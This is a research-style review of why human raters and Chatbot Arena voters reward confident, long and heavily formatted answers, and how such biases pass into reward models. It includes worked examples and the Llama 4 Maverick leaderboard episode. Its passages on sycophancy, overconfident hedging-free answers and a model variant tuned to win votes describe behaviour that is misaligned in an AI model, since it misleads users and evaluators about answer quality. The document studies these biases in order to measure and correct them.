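Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. For factual errors, the raters' figure was 57% of the researchers' with the cautious preamble, 21% with no preamble and 9% with the assertive one. Tie-breaking can't explain this, because the raters marked errors in each output and didn't have to pick a winner.

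The size of the effect is uncertain. The 300 outputs were split across five conditions, about 60 in each, so the researchers' error rates have standard errors of about five percentage points. That is too imprecise to establish that assertive outputs contain more errors than cautious ones. The gap between the raters' and researchers' rates widened from about 5 points to 22, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers knew what they were testing and could recognise assertive answers, so they may have searched those more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment, they used the most common verdict among four raters. If they did the same here, an error that only one rater noticed would not be counted.

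The preambles changed content as well as tone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them. These differences don't explain why the raters found more errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones.

Many raters probably didn't look facts up. They received £0.60 for each pair of texts they checked for seven types of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Tone may have influenced them most where they hadn't checked the facts.

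Complex language didn't have the same effect. Raters marked factual errors in fewer of the complex outputs than the simply worded ones (4.4%, compared with 5.1%), but the researchers also found fewer (18.6%, compared with 25.0%). However, raters overlooked repetition in both complex and assertive text. The researchers found it in 10.5% of assertive outputs and the raters in 1.2%. People can notice repetition without outside knowledge, so an assertive tone may create a good general impression as well as a belief that the facts are right.

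Another test by Hosking and colleagues supports this. They sometimes showed raters an output written for a different request. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the request. The raters seem to have formed an overall opinion that influenced their answers to the specific questions.

### How much factual errors lower the overall score

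In the earlier experiment, one group marked errors in 900 outputs and another scored their overall quality. Hosking and colleagues used Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that drops predictors of little value, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten error types lowered it. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones.

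Raters may have cared little about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. The assertiveness experiment makes the second explanation plausible for at least some of the effect, because its raters missed most of the errors that the researchers found. Missed errors can also shrink the penalty estimated by the regression, because the two groups of outputs become more alike if many outputs marked as accurate contain errors. The study also suggests that attention matters, since people who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had only rated quality.

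Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68), more so than complexity did (0.53). Hosking and colleagues note that the influence could run either way, because raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive. The preambles give some evidence that tone affects ratings, since the assertive one raised quality scores slightly and outputs with the cautious one scored lowest. This suggests that raters penalise doubt more than they reward confidence.

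### Hedges and plain statements

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar pattern in existing preference data. They searched four datasets for "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In paired comparisons, raters preferred weakeners 8% less often than strengtheners and 9% less often than plain statements.

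An experiment in the same paper suggests that people take the absence of doubt as confidence, so a model can sound sure simply by leaving out hedges. Twenty-five people saw difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". They then decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on it about 10% of the time when the opening expressed doubt and nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty. They also relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening such as "The answer is".

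This may also explain an apparent conflict with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). (Sycophancy is seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistake.) Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. A logistic regression on these features predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. In their online summary, they list assertiveness among the features that predicted a choice. An answer can count as more assertive because it hedges less, even if it contains no strengtheners, so the two studies may be describing the same preference.

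In the regression, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, with everything else equal. Truthfulness raised the chance, and so did matching the user's beliefs, which was consistently one of the best predictors. These effects can add up. If truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user each had the maximum effect, an untruthful answer with the other two features would beat a truthful answer with neither 56% of the time. GPT-4 had to judge truthfulness from the text. If a confident tone made it more likely to rate an answer as truthful, the estimate for truthfulness would include some of the effect of tone.

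Sharma and colleagues also tested people directly on 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and crowdworkers, who couldn't use the internet, chose between an answer that corrected it with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed with it. Each false answer was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096. Workers tended to prefer the correct answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Some workers may have shared the misconception, and the false answers were persuasive in other ways besides tone, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of confidence alone. But it shows that people trying to judge substance can choose a false answer because it is well argued.

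### Evidence from trained models

Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Among outputs that raters considered equally good, Llama 2 13B Chat's sounded more assertive than the other models' and Command 52B's sounded less assertive. Meta trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning on the model's own new answers, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. Both models therefore learned from human preferences, but by different methods, and they also differ in size and training data. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would start from equivalent base models.

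Zhou and colleagues made a closer comparison within OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base model and the version trained only on example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version with RLHF did the opposite. Raters' choices in the four datasets would explain why the RLHF version used fewer weakeners, but not why it used more strengtheners. OpenAI may have used other preference data, or other parts of the training may have had an effect.

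They also scored replies to questions about capitals with an open reward model trained on the four datasets. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those with strengtheners 0.82 and those with weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.89 gap between plain openings and those with weakeners means raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the datasets show. But these replies consisted only of opening words and never named a capital, so the gap may be much smaller for complete answers.

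### Longer explanations and trust

Length can also affect what people believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o wrote each answer at one of three levels of stated confidence and one of three lengths. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about 9 words. The short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115.

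People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident or when the explanation was longer. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, where chance would be 50%.

A rater may therefore prefer a longer answer because it seems more likely to be true, even if they don't like length for its own sake. The experiment shows how length could change the perceived quality gap, which would appear in the additive model as a liking for length. Because participants judged one answer at a time, it doesn't show how often this effect would change a choice between two answers.

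A smaller experiment had a similar result on a different task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations of earlier answers. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

People often feel sure of their wrong verdicts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved evidence or a model's explanations, and their confidence in their wrong judgements averaged more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers who discard choices that raters marked as uncertain would therefore keep many choices in which a persuasive answer had misled the rater.

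### When confidence is a fair sign of correctness

Raters who trust a confident answer may be acting sensibly, because tone can help them judge which answer is right. Zhou and colleagues told nine models from 2023 to express how sure they were on multiple-choice questions. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and those that expressed uncertainty 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. If a rater who can't check the facts sees one answer of each kind, and these rates apply independently, the confident answer is the right one in 71% of the cases where only one is right.

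Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied a related preference, for agreement, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They re-examined 18,060 pairs from the Anthropic dataset and judged whether each user's claim was valid. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, so raters often rewarded agreement where it was appropriate. In votes from Chatbot Arena, however, the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points. A study of tone would need the same kind of split to show whether raters reward confidence more when the answer is right.

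The 71% figure probably overstates how much tone reveals within a preference pair. Models should hedge more on hard questions, so some of the difference between 53% and 32% comes from question difficulty, which is the same for both answers in a pair. If the answers come from two models, the more confident one may simply come from the model that hedges less. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT and Llama 2 models strongly favoured strengtheners, while Claude 2 was more balanced.

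A confident tone is also a less reliable sign that an answer is correct when something other than the model's knowledge sets that tone. Hosking and colleagues set it deliberately with preambles in their experiment, and a developer does the same by asking for an authoritative assistant. Training can also have this effect if it teaches a model to drop its hedges whether or not it knows the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports another distortion in newer models, which on one set of questions stated a confidence about 10 percentage points higher on average when an answer was presented as their own. The increase was 17 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but less than 2 for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested.

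People can learn how far to trust a model's tone if they find out when its answers were wrong. In a longer version of the capitals game, Zhou and colleagues told participants after each of 50 questions whether the agent had been right. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

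When the agent instead gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20, participants relied on 73% of them. This may have been reasonable, because about 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were right. Relying on all of them would have earned an average of 0.32 points each, compared with zero for looking them up. But the experience also affected the remaining 30 rounds, where participants made the right decision only 86% of the time even though the agent's tone was accurate again. A later study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), extends the finding on overreliance to GPT-4o and to languages other than English.

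A rater who never learns which answers were wrong can't adjust in this way. Steyvers and colleagues examined the possible effect of a better match between tone and knowledge by keeping only the judgements from their experiment where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, measured by the probability it gave its own answer. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

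In the same study, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were no better at judging the answers. These were ordinary participants assessing themselves, so the result is weak evidence about specialists. Doctors or programmers could judge cautious and confident versions of each answer in a planted-error test like the one proposed earlier, to measure how a confident tone affects them.

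## Formatting and length in public votes between chatbots

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, so unlike paid raters, who judge answers to questions that someone else wrote, they know what they want from an answer, even if they can't tell whether it is correct. The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote for either one, a tie or "both bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names as soon as someone has voted and ignores any vote cast after that, which makes it harder to reward a favourite company.

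LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Among the later ones, 26% involved code, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and slightly more than half were in English. Voters can declare a tie, and do so in roughly a third of votes, so they have less need to settle close calls by length or formatting than raters who must pick a winner.

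### A regression with terms for style

A common complaint about the ranking was that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, stood unexpectedly high, while Anthropic's Claude models stood lower than many users thought they deserved. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, responded in August 2024 with *Does style matter?*, which introduced a correction called style control.

The ordinary ranking gives each model a single strength, β, and fits these strengths to the votes with the Bradley–Terry model. For each vote, the researchers enter 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, so the prediction depends only on the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four terms:

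log-odds that the left answer wins = β(left) − β(right) + γ₁ · length gap + γ₂ · heading gap + γ₃ · list gap + γ₄ · bold gap

This is the regression that Stiennon and colleagues had fitted to summaries, with three formatting terms added. LMSYS measures length in tokens and counts the headings, list elements and bold passages in each answer's Markdown, the plain-text code that chatbots use for formatting. It then calculates each gap as a proportion:

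gap = (left − right) / (left + right)

A 20-token difference gives a length gap of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The formula is less suitable for headings, because one heading against none and ten against none both give a gap of 1. A voter who likes one heading but dislikes ten therefore looks inconsistent. LMSYS normalises the gaps to make their coefficients comparable.

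The regression estimates all the β and γ values together, and LMSYS then ranks the models by β alone. In effect, the new ranking predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four style terms, with the formatting terms only, and with length only:

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
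| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If one normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time. An answer one unit ahead in list elements wins 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large, because answers with more list elements also tend to be longer. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers.

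Voters may care about layout even though the formatting coefficients are small, because each coefficient averages over requests that suit a list and requests that don't. People preferred lists much more strongly in the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, but many of the questions in that experiment suited a list.

### Models that rose and fell

The table shows how the ranks of five models changed. The first four columns of ranks cover all prompts, and the last two cover a category of hard prompts. Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate, and five models originally shared sixth place.

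| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Hard prompts, no control | Hard prompts, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose, as the ranking's critics would have expected. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts. A version of ChatGPT stayed first throughout.

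Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, but only two when LMSYS controlled for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. The size of a correction depends on both the coefficient and how much a model's answers differ from its opponents'. Claude 3 Opus probably used less formatting than its rivals but wrote answers of more typical length.

The new ranks are reliable only if the regression can separate a model's style from its strength, which requires the model's style to vary. If a model always wrote answers twice as long as everyone else's, it would be hard to separate the effect of length from that of content. The coefficient for length therefore depends heavily on battles in which a model's answer was unusually long or short compared with its opponent's. But as with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, a longer answer may say more.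 LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is longer and may also be better. The style-controlled ranking would then give the model too little credit for its reasoning.

Refusals could cause a similar error. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that, in battles between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so when a voter rejects one, a regression with no term for refusals may attribute the loss to brevity. This would exaggerate the effect of length and compensate Claude for a real fault in its answers. LMSYS mentions refusal-related words as a possible extra feature but didn't include them in this version.

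### A second platform and the effect of waiting

Votes in Scale AI's rival ranking also favour long answers. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks people to compare a reply from the model they are using with one from another model. They can choose either reply, "both good" or "both bad". A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw rates also reflect differences in quality between the models. After Scale AI controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

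Formatting also affected votes, although some of the differences came from the platform. Scale AI showed the models' output unchanged, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use Markdown in that setting. When the regression controlled for Markdown, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. A developer could have made o3's answers more popular by asking for formatting, without improving its reasoning.

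Scale AI also found that people tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Its researchers suggest that users may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer. If so, loading time is an unusually clear superficial cue, because it isn't part of the answer. But a model may also take longer because it reasons more about a particular question, which may improve the reply. Scale AI acknowledges that its regression may leave out such factors. Adding a random delay to finished replies would show whether the wait itself attracts votes.

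### Cheerful answers and emojis

In April 2025, the Arena researchers extended style control to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted the emojis in each answer and had a Gemini model classify its tone on five levels, from very negative to very positive. They told the model to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself and to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject.

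Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. In the regression, which also controls for length, formatting and the models' strengths, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, much smaller than the 0.238 for length. The coefficient for the number of emojis was close to zero, at −0.004.

Tone also varies with correctness, as the sample answers in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* illustrate. The negative example answers a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It tells the user that they needn't have said Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejects this answer may dislike its tone, its arithmetic or both. The very negative example, by contrast, reasonably responds that it is nonsense to ask when Egypt was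 transported across the Golden Gate Bridge.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for insults, with prompts like "Roast me", and so wanted a harsh reply. For those prompts, controlling for tone would remove part of what made the answer good.

### The ranking since 2025

Style control began as an alternative to the main ranking. An early 2025 copy of the ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows the ordinary rank in the first column and the style-controlled rank in the second. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* describes the style-controlled version as the default view for text in October 2026, though the change may have come well before then. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site returned its ranking of search-assisted models to the ordinary method, because style had different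 effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

Arena has since used the same technique for influences other than style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of conversations with a single model into battles between two models. In those votes it found a bias towards the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. In May 2026 it added a regression term for each. Arena discards any of these comparisons that users skip, so it counts only votes for a winner. This presumably removes some near-ties, but the data no longer show how many.

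The second of those terms could also remove some real quality. LMArena found in 2025 that Gemini models did better in later turns when the previous reply also came from a Gemini model. Voters may like a consistent voice, but a model may also write better replies when the earlier text resembles its own.

Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, because it considers their votes arbitrary. Random votes weaken the estimated effects of both strength and style, so this filter should make the coefficients more accurate. It wouldn't remove votes from someone who reliably picks the longer answer without reading either one, unless that pattern was unusual enough.

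### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model. The launch announcement, reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's blog, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". The score put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public version noticed that it didn't write the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen in LMArena's battles.

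LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Meta had labelled the model as experimental, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the company acknowledged using that version. The complaint was that many people had taken the score to describe the model they could download.

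LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*). It also shared last place among 13 models on Scale AI's platform in September 2025, even with style control, although several of its opponents were newer.

The episode shows that two models with almost the same name can get very different results in public votes, and that a developer can tune a model to win those votes. The style-controlled ranking only partly supports the idea that emojis and enthusiasm lifted a mediocre model to second place. The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena controlled for style. If length, headings, lists and bold text had accounted for its whole advantage, and the regression had measured their effects correctly, it would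 have fallen to about the same rank as the public version.

Tone might account for some of the remaining gap. Chen and colleagues list the experimental version among the models that dropped when they controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, but it is an average over all models and may not apply to one that used them so heavily. The experimental version may also have given more useful answers. Training a model on human preferences can improve both how well it follows instructions and how it presents its replies, and Meta's phrase "experimental chat version" doesn't specify what else the company changed.

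Researchers could use the published battles to test whether style or content gave the experimental version its advantage. An editor could rewrite its answers in the public version's plainer style, keeping every claim, and new voters could compare the originals and the rewrites with the public version's answers to the same prompts. If the rewrites lost most of the advantage, style would explain it. If they kept winning, the experimental version must have had better content.

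Developers can also benefit from voters' taste in style without training a model on it. According to Arena's FAQ, companies test variants on the site under codenames before deciding what to release. Suppose a company tests ten variants that are equally accurate but differ in tone and layout, then publishes the score of the most popular one. Its rank will partly reflect style, even if the company did not try to make the model more pleasing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises private testing and selective reporting of scores on the site. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which it puts at 40.9% rather than 8.8%.

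Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. Since September 2025, when Arena has first tested a model anonymously, it has also marked the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. These rules make it harder for a company to advertise one version and release another, but the company can still give the released version a style that voters like.

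### One style weight for every battle

Style control, like Stiennon and colleagues' regression, gives each feature the same weight in every comparison, so it can't show whether voters rely more on length when two answers are nearly equal. If they do, the ranking will be distorted, because a single average weight corrects too little in those close comparisons and too much when one answer is clearly better. A model that writes long answers and wins many battles on content would lose credit for wins that length didn't cause.

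Comparing battles between evenly matched models with battles between a strong and a weak one could miss a real tendency to choose by length when two answers are nearly equal. Such a tendency should make the length coefficient larger in the evenly matched battles. But Tang and colleagues' study of draws suggests that a strong model and a weak one often give equally good answers, and that two strong models can give very different ones. Both groups would therefore mix near-ties and clear wins.

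LMSYS's correction for style moved some models further on hard prompts than overall. GPT-4o mini fell seven places on hard prompts and five overall, while Claude 3 Opus rose seven places on hard prompts and six overall. This is some reason to doubt that style matters only for easy questions, but changes in rank also depend on how close the models' scores are. It is also unclear what effect difficulty should have. Hard questions leave more room for one answer to be better, which should make voters rely less on style, but they also make the better answer harder to recognize, which should make voters rely more on style.

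Scale AI split some of its votes by prompt difficulty to compare Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it replies. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were the majority. This fits the view that ordinary conversations produce many near-ties, because extra reasoning often doesn't lead to an answer that people prefer, but it doesn't show what decided those votes.

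LMArena found that its style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. If better models produced more near-ties and voters settled them by length, the coefficient for length should have grown. But users also asked more hard questions and more coding questions over the same period, and that shift could have offset any growth.

Mathematics offers a more direct measure of the quality gap because many answers can be checked. LMArena's public dataset includes the full conversations, the votes, and the counts of tokens and formatting elements that style control uses. If the 7% share holds throughout, nearly 10,000 of the conversations are mathematical. Researchers could separate the battles in which both answers are correct from those in which only one is, then estimate the weight of length in each group. A larger weight when both are correct would suggest that voters fall back on length when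 correctness doesn't decide the matter. Researchers would also have to allow for the quality of the explanations, because a long answer often includes the working, which a student may need.

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Formatting would be the easiest feature to test. The site could remove the heading and bold formatting from one randomly chosen answer in each test battle without changing a word, then compare the votes with those in unaltered battles. This wouldn't work for length, since shortening an answer means deciding what to leave out.

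## How consistently broken near-ties teach a reward model style

A reward model scores each answer on its own, so it can't exactly reproduce the choices of raters who use length only to decide close calls. Training on those choices produces a compromise, a model that also rewards length when one answer is clearly better.

### A fit with two weights

Suppose raters compare pairs in which one answer is always one unit longer than the other, say 100 words. In 60% of the pairs, one answer is better by one unit of quality and wins 90% of the time, whatever its length. The better answer is the longer one in half of these pairs. In the remaining 40%, the answers tie in quality and the longer one wins 75% of the time.

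A developer fits a score with two weights to these choices:

r = a · quality + b · length

When one answer is better, its score gap is a + b if it is also longer and a − b if it is shorter. In a near-tie, the longer answer's gap is b. With a large number of pairs, the logistic loss is lowest when

σ(a + b) + σ(a − b) = 1.8

0.3 · [σ(a + b) − σ(a − b)] = 0.4 · [0.75 − σ(b)]

The first equation makes the better answer's predicted win rate average 90%. The second balances the effects of near-ties and clear pairs on the length weight b. Near-ties push b up until σ(b) reaches 75%. Clear pairs push it down, because any length weight makes the better answer's predicted win rate depend on length when it shouldn't.

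The solution is a ≈ 2.38 and b ≈ 0.69. With these weights, the better answer should win 95.6% of the time when it is longer and 84.4% when it is shorter, an average of 90%. The longer answer should win 66.6% of near-ties. The raters' actual rates are 90%, 90% and 75%, so all three predictions are wrong, but no other pair of weights fits better overall.

If the raters had tossed a coin in near-ties, the 0.75 would be 0.5, and the solution would be a = 2.20 and b = 0. The length weight therefore comes entirely from raters consistently breaking near-ties in favor of the longer answer. The table shows how this weight grows with the share of near-ties when the longer answer wins 75% of them.

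| Share of near-ties | Quality weight | Length weight | Extra words that cancel one unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 20% | 2.27 | 0.42 | 540 |
| 40% | 2.38 | 0.69 | 340 |
| 80% | 2.57 | 1.00 | 260 |

If every pair in the dataset were a near-tie, the length weight would be 1.10, the gap at which σ equals 75%. When 40% of the pairs are near-ties, the weight is already almost two thirds of that.

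### Length in pairs where raters ignored it

These raters would choose the better answer 90% of the time even if the other one were 400 words longer. But the fitted score is about 0.4 points higher for the longer, worse answer (4 × 0.69 − 2.38), which predicts that it will win 59% of the time.

This problem does not show up in the training data, because length gaps there never exceed 100 words and the better answer always scores higher. A developer who chooses between reward models by ordinary accuracy checks will even pick the one with the length weight. That model predicts the rater's choice in 90% of clear pairs and 75% of near-ties, or 84% of all pairs. The model without the weight does no better than chance in near-ties and is right in 74% of all pairs.

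A larger or more flexible reward model can't avoid the compromise as long as it gives each answer a single score. Take a good long answer, a good short one, a bad long one and a bad short one. Whatever their scores, simple subtraction shows that

(good long − bad short) − (good short − bad long) = (good long − good short) + (bad long − bad short)

To match the raters' choices, the left side must be zero, because the good answer wins 90% of the time in both comparisons. Each gap on the right must be 1.10, because the longer answer wins 75% of the time in both near-ties. The right side is then 2.20, so the two requirements contradict each other. Intransitive choices are a more extreme case of the same problem. A model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner could learn the fallback, but standard RLHF needs a score for each answer on its own.

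### The result of Moya and colleagues

Moya and colleagues derive a more general result for DPO. They study a model that rates an answer by a weighted sum of its features, some of which are causal, meaning that they determine how good the answer is. The others are spurious features, which help to predict the label in the training data but don't determine quality. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. With one feature of each kind, their formula for the weight at which training settles reduces to

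style weight = (2/β) · (C · m_s − K · m_c) / (C · S − K²)

Here m_s and m_c are the average differences in style and quality between chosen and rejected answers. S and C are the averages of the squares of these differences, and K is the average of their product. β is the strength of DPO's penalty for departing from the starting model, and β = 1 for an ordinary reward model.

In the formula, a reward model can learn style in two ways. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, occurs when chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average, so m_s isn't zero. The second, which they call correlation leakage, occurs when the feature tends to accompany quality, so K isn't zero.

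The worked example has only the first. In clear pairs, the chosen answer is longer as often as it is shorter, so these pairs add nothing to m_s. In near-ties, the chosen answer is longer 75% of the time and shorter 25% of the time, so it is 0.5 units longer on average. Near-ties are 40% of the data, so m_s is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With C = 0.6, S = 1 and K = 0, the style weight is 0.4/β.

With β = 1, the formula gives a length weight of 0.4, well below the exact 0.69. It replaces the curve σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4, which works when score gaps are much smaller than 1, but in the example they reach 3. The real curve is nearly flat there, so increasing the length weight changes the predictions for clear pairs only slightly, and those pairs do little to limit the weight. At 0.69, their downward effect on the weight is about a third of what it would be with the straight line. In simulations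 by Moya and colleagues, when the gaps grew too large for the linear approximation, adding second-order terms made the theory match the learned weights again.

The reward model begins to learn length from the first training step. When all scores start equal, each weight moves in proportion to the average difference in its feature, which is 0.2 for length and 0.48 for quality. The model therefore learns length a little less than half as fast as quality at the start.

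Correlation leakage would appear if better answers were usually longer, as they often are in real data. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in three quarters of the clear pairs, and the raters behave as before. The exact fit then gives a quality weight of 2.01 and a length weight of 0.69. Because length now also predicts the winner in most clear pairs, the fit puts less weight on quality, and 290 extra words offset one unit of quality.

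In this example, the correlation alone does not give length any weight. If raters choose at random in near-ties, the two terms in the numerator cancel and the length weight is zero, because quality already explains every pattern that length could. Moya and colleagues allow for such cases in their theorem by claiming only that the weight is "generically" nonzero. But real reward models detect quality imperfectly, so length can gain some weight as a sign of the quality they miss, even if raters break every near-tie at random.

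### Why more data doesn't remove the weight

Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after training into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the situations in which people use the model, and it stays the same however many pairs of the same kind a developer collects. In the worked example, going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 would reduce the standard error of the length weight from about 0.1 to about 0.01, but the weight being estimated would still be 0.69.

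The weight is harmless as long as length and quality are related as they were in training. Moya and colleagues tested what happens when such a relation changes by training a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data, irrelevant features such as building age and lobby size were correlated with them. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when it was removed, and 64% when it was reversed. A smaller neural network was about 25% accurate when the correlation was reversed, and more training data didn't improve its accuracy.

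The theory assumes that people's preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. Raters who break near-ties by length violate this assumption, since making one of two equal answers longer changes which one they pick. Applying the result to this fallback therefore extends the paper. The formula still holds because it uses only averages over the chosen and rejected answers, whatever led to the choices. Under the paper's assumption, any style weight is an error, but with fallback raters the weight correctly predicts the outcome of near-ties and is wrong only because it also applies to clear pairs. If raters liked length equally in all pairs, a reward model with the same weight would describe them accurately.

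### Whether near-tie labels are only noise

Labels on near-ties average out in a large dataset only if raters break the ties at random. If the labels consistently favor one style, such as longer answers, the reward model learns that preference, and more data won't remove it. The fit depends only on the pooled rate, so the result is the same whether every rater picks the longer answer 75% of the time or half of them always pick it while the rest toss a coin.

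The objection is stronger as a point about size, because most leans that researchers have measured are much weaker than 75%. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters chose the longer of two Reddit summaries from the same model between 54% and 57% of the time. If the longer answer won only 55% of the near-ties in the example, the length weight would be 0.13, and about 1,700 extra words would be needed to cancel one unit of quality. But 170 extra words would still cancel a lead of a tenth of a unit. So a weak lean is unlikely to make a reward model prefer badly wrong answers, but it can decide between answers that differ by a small error.

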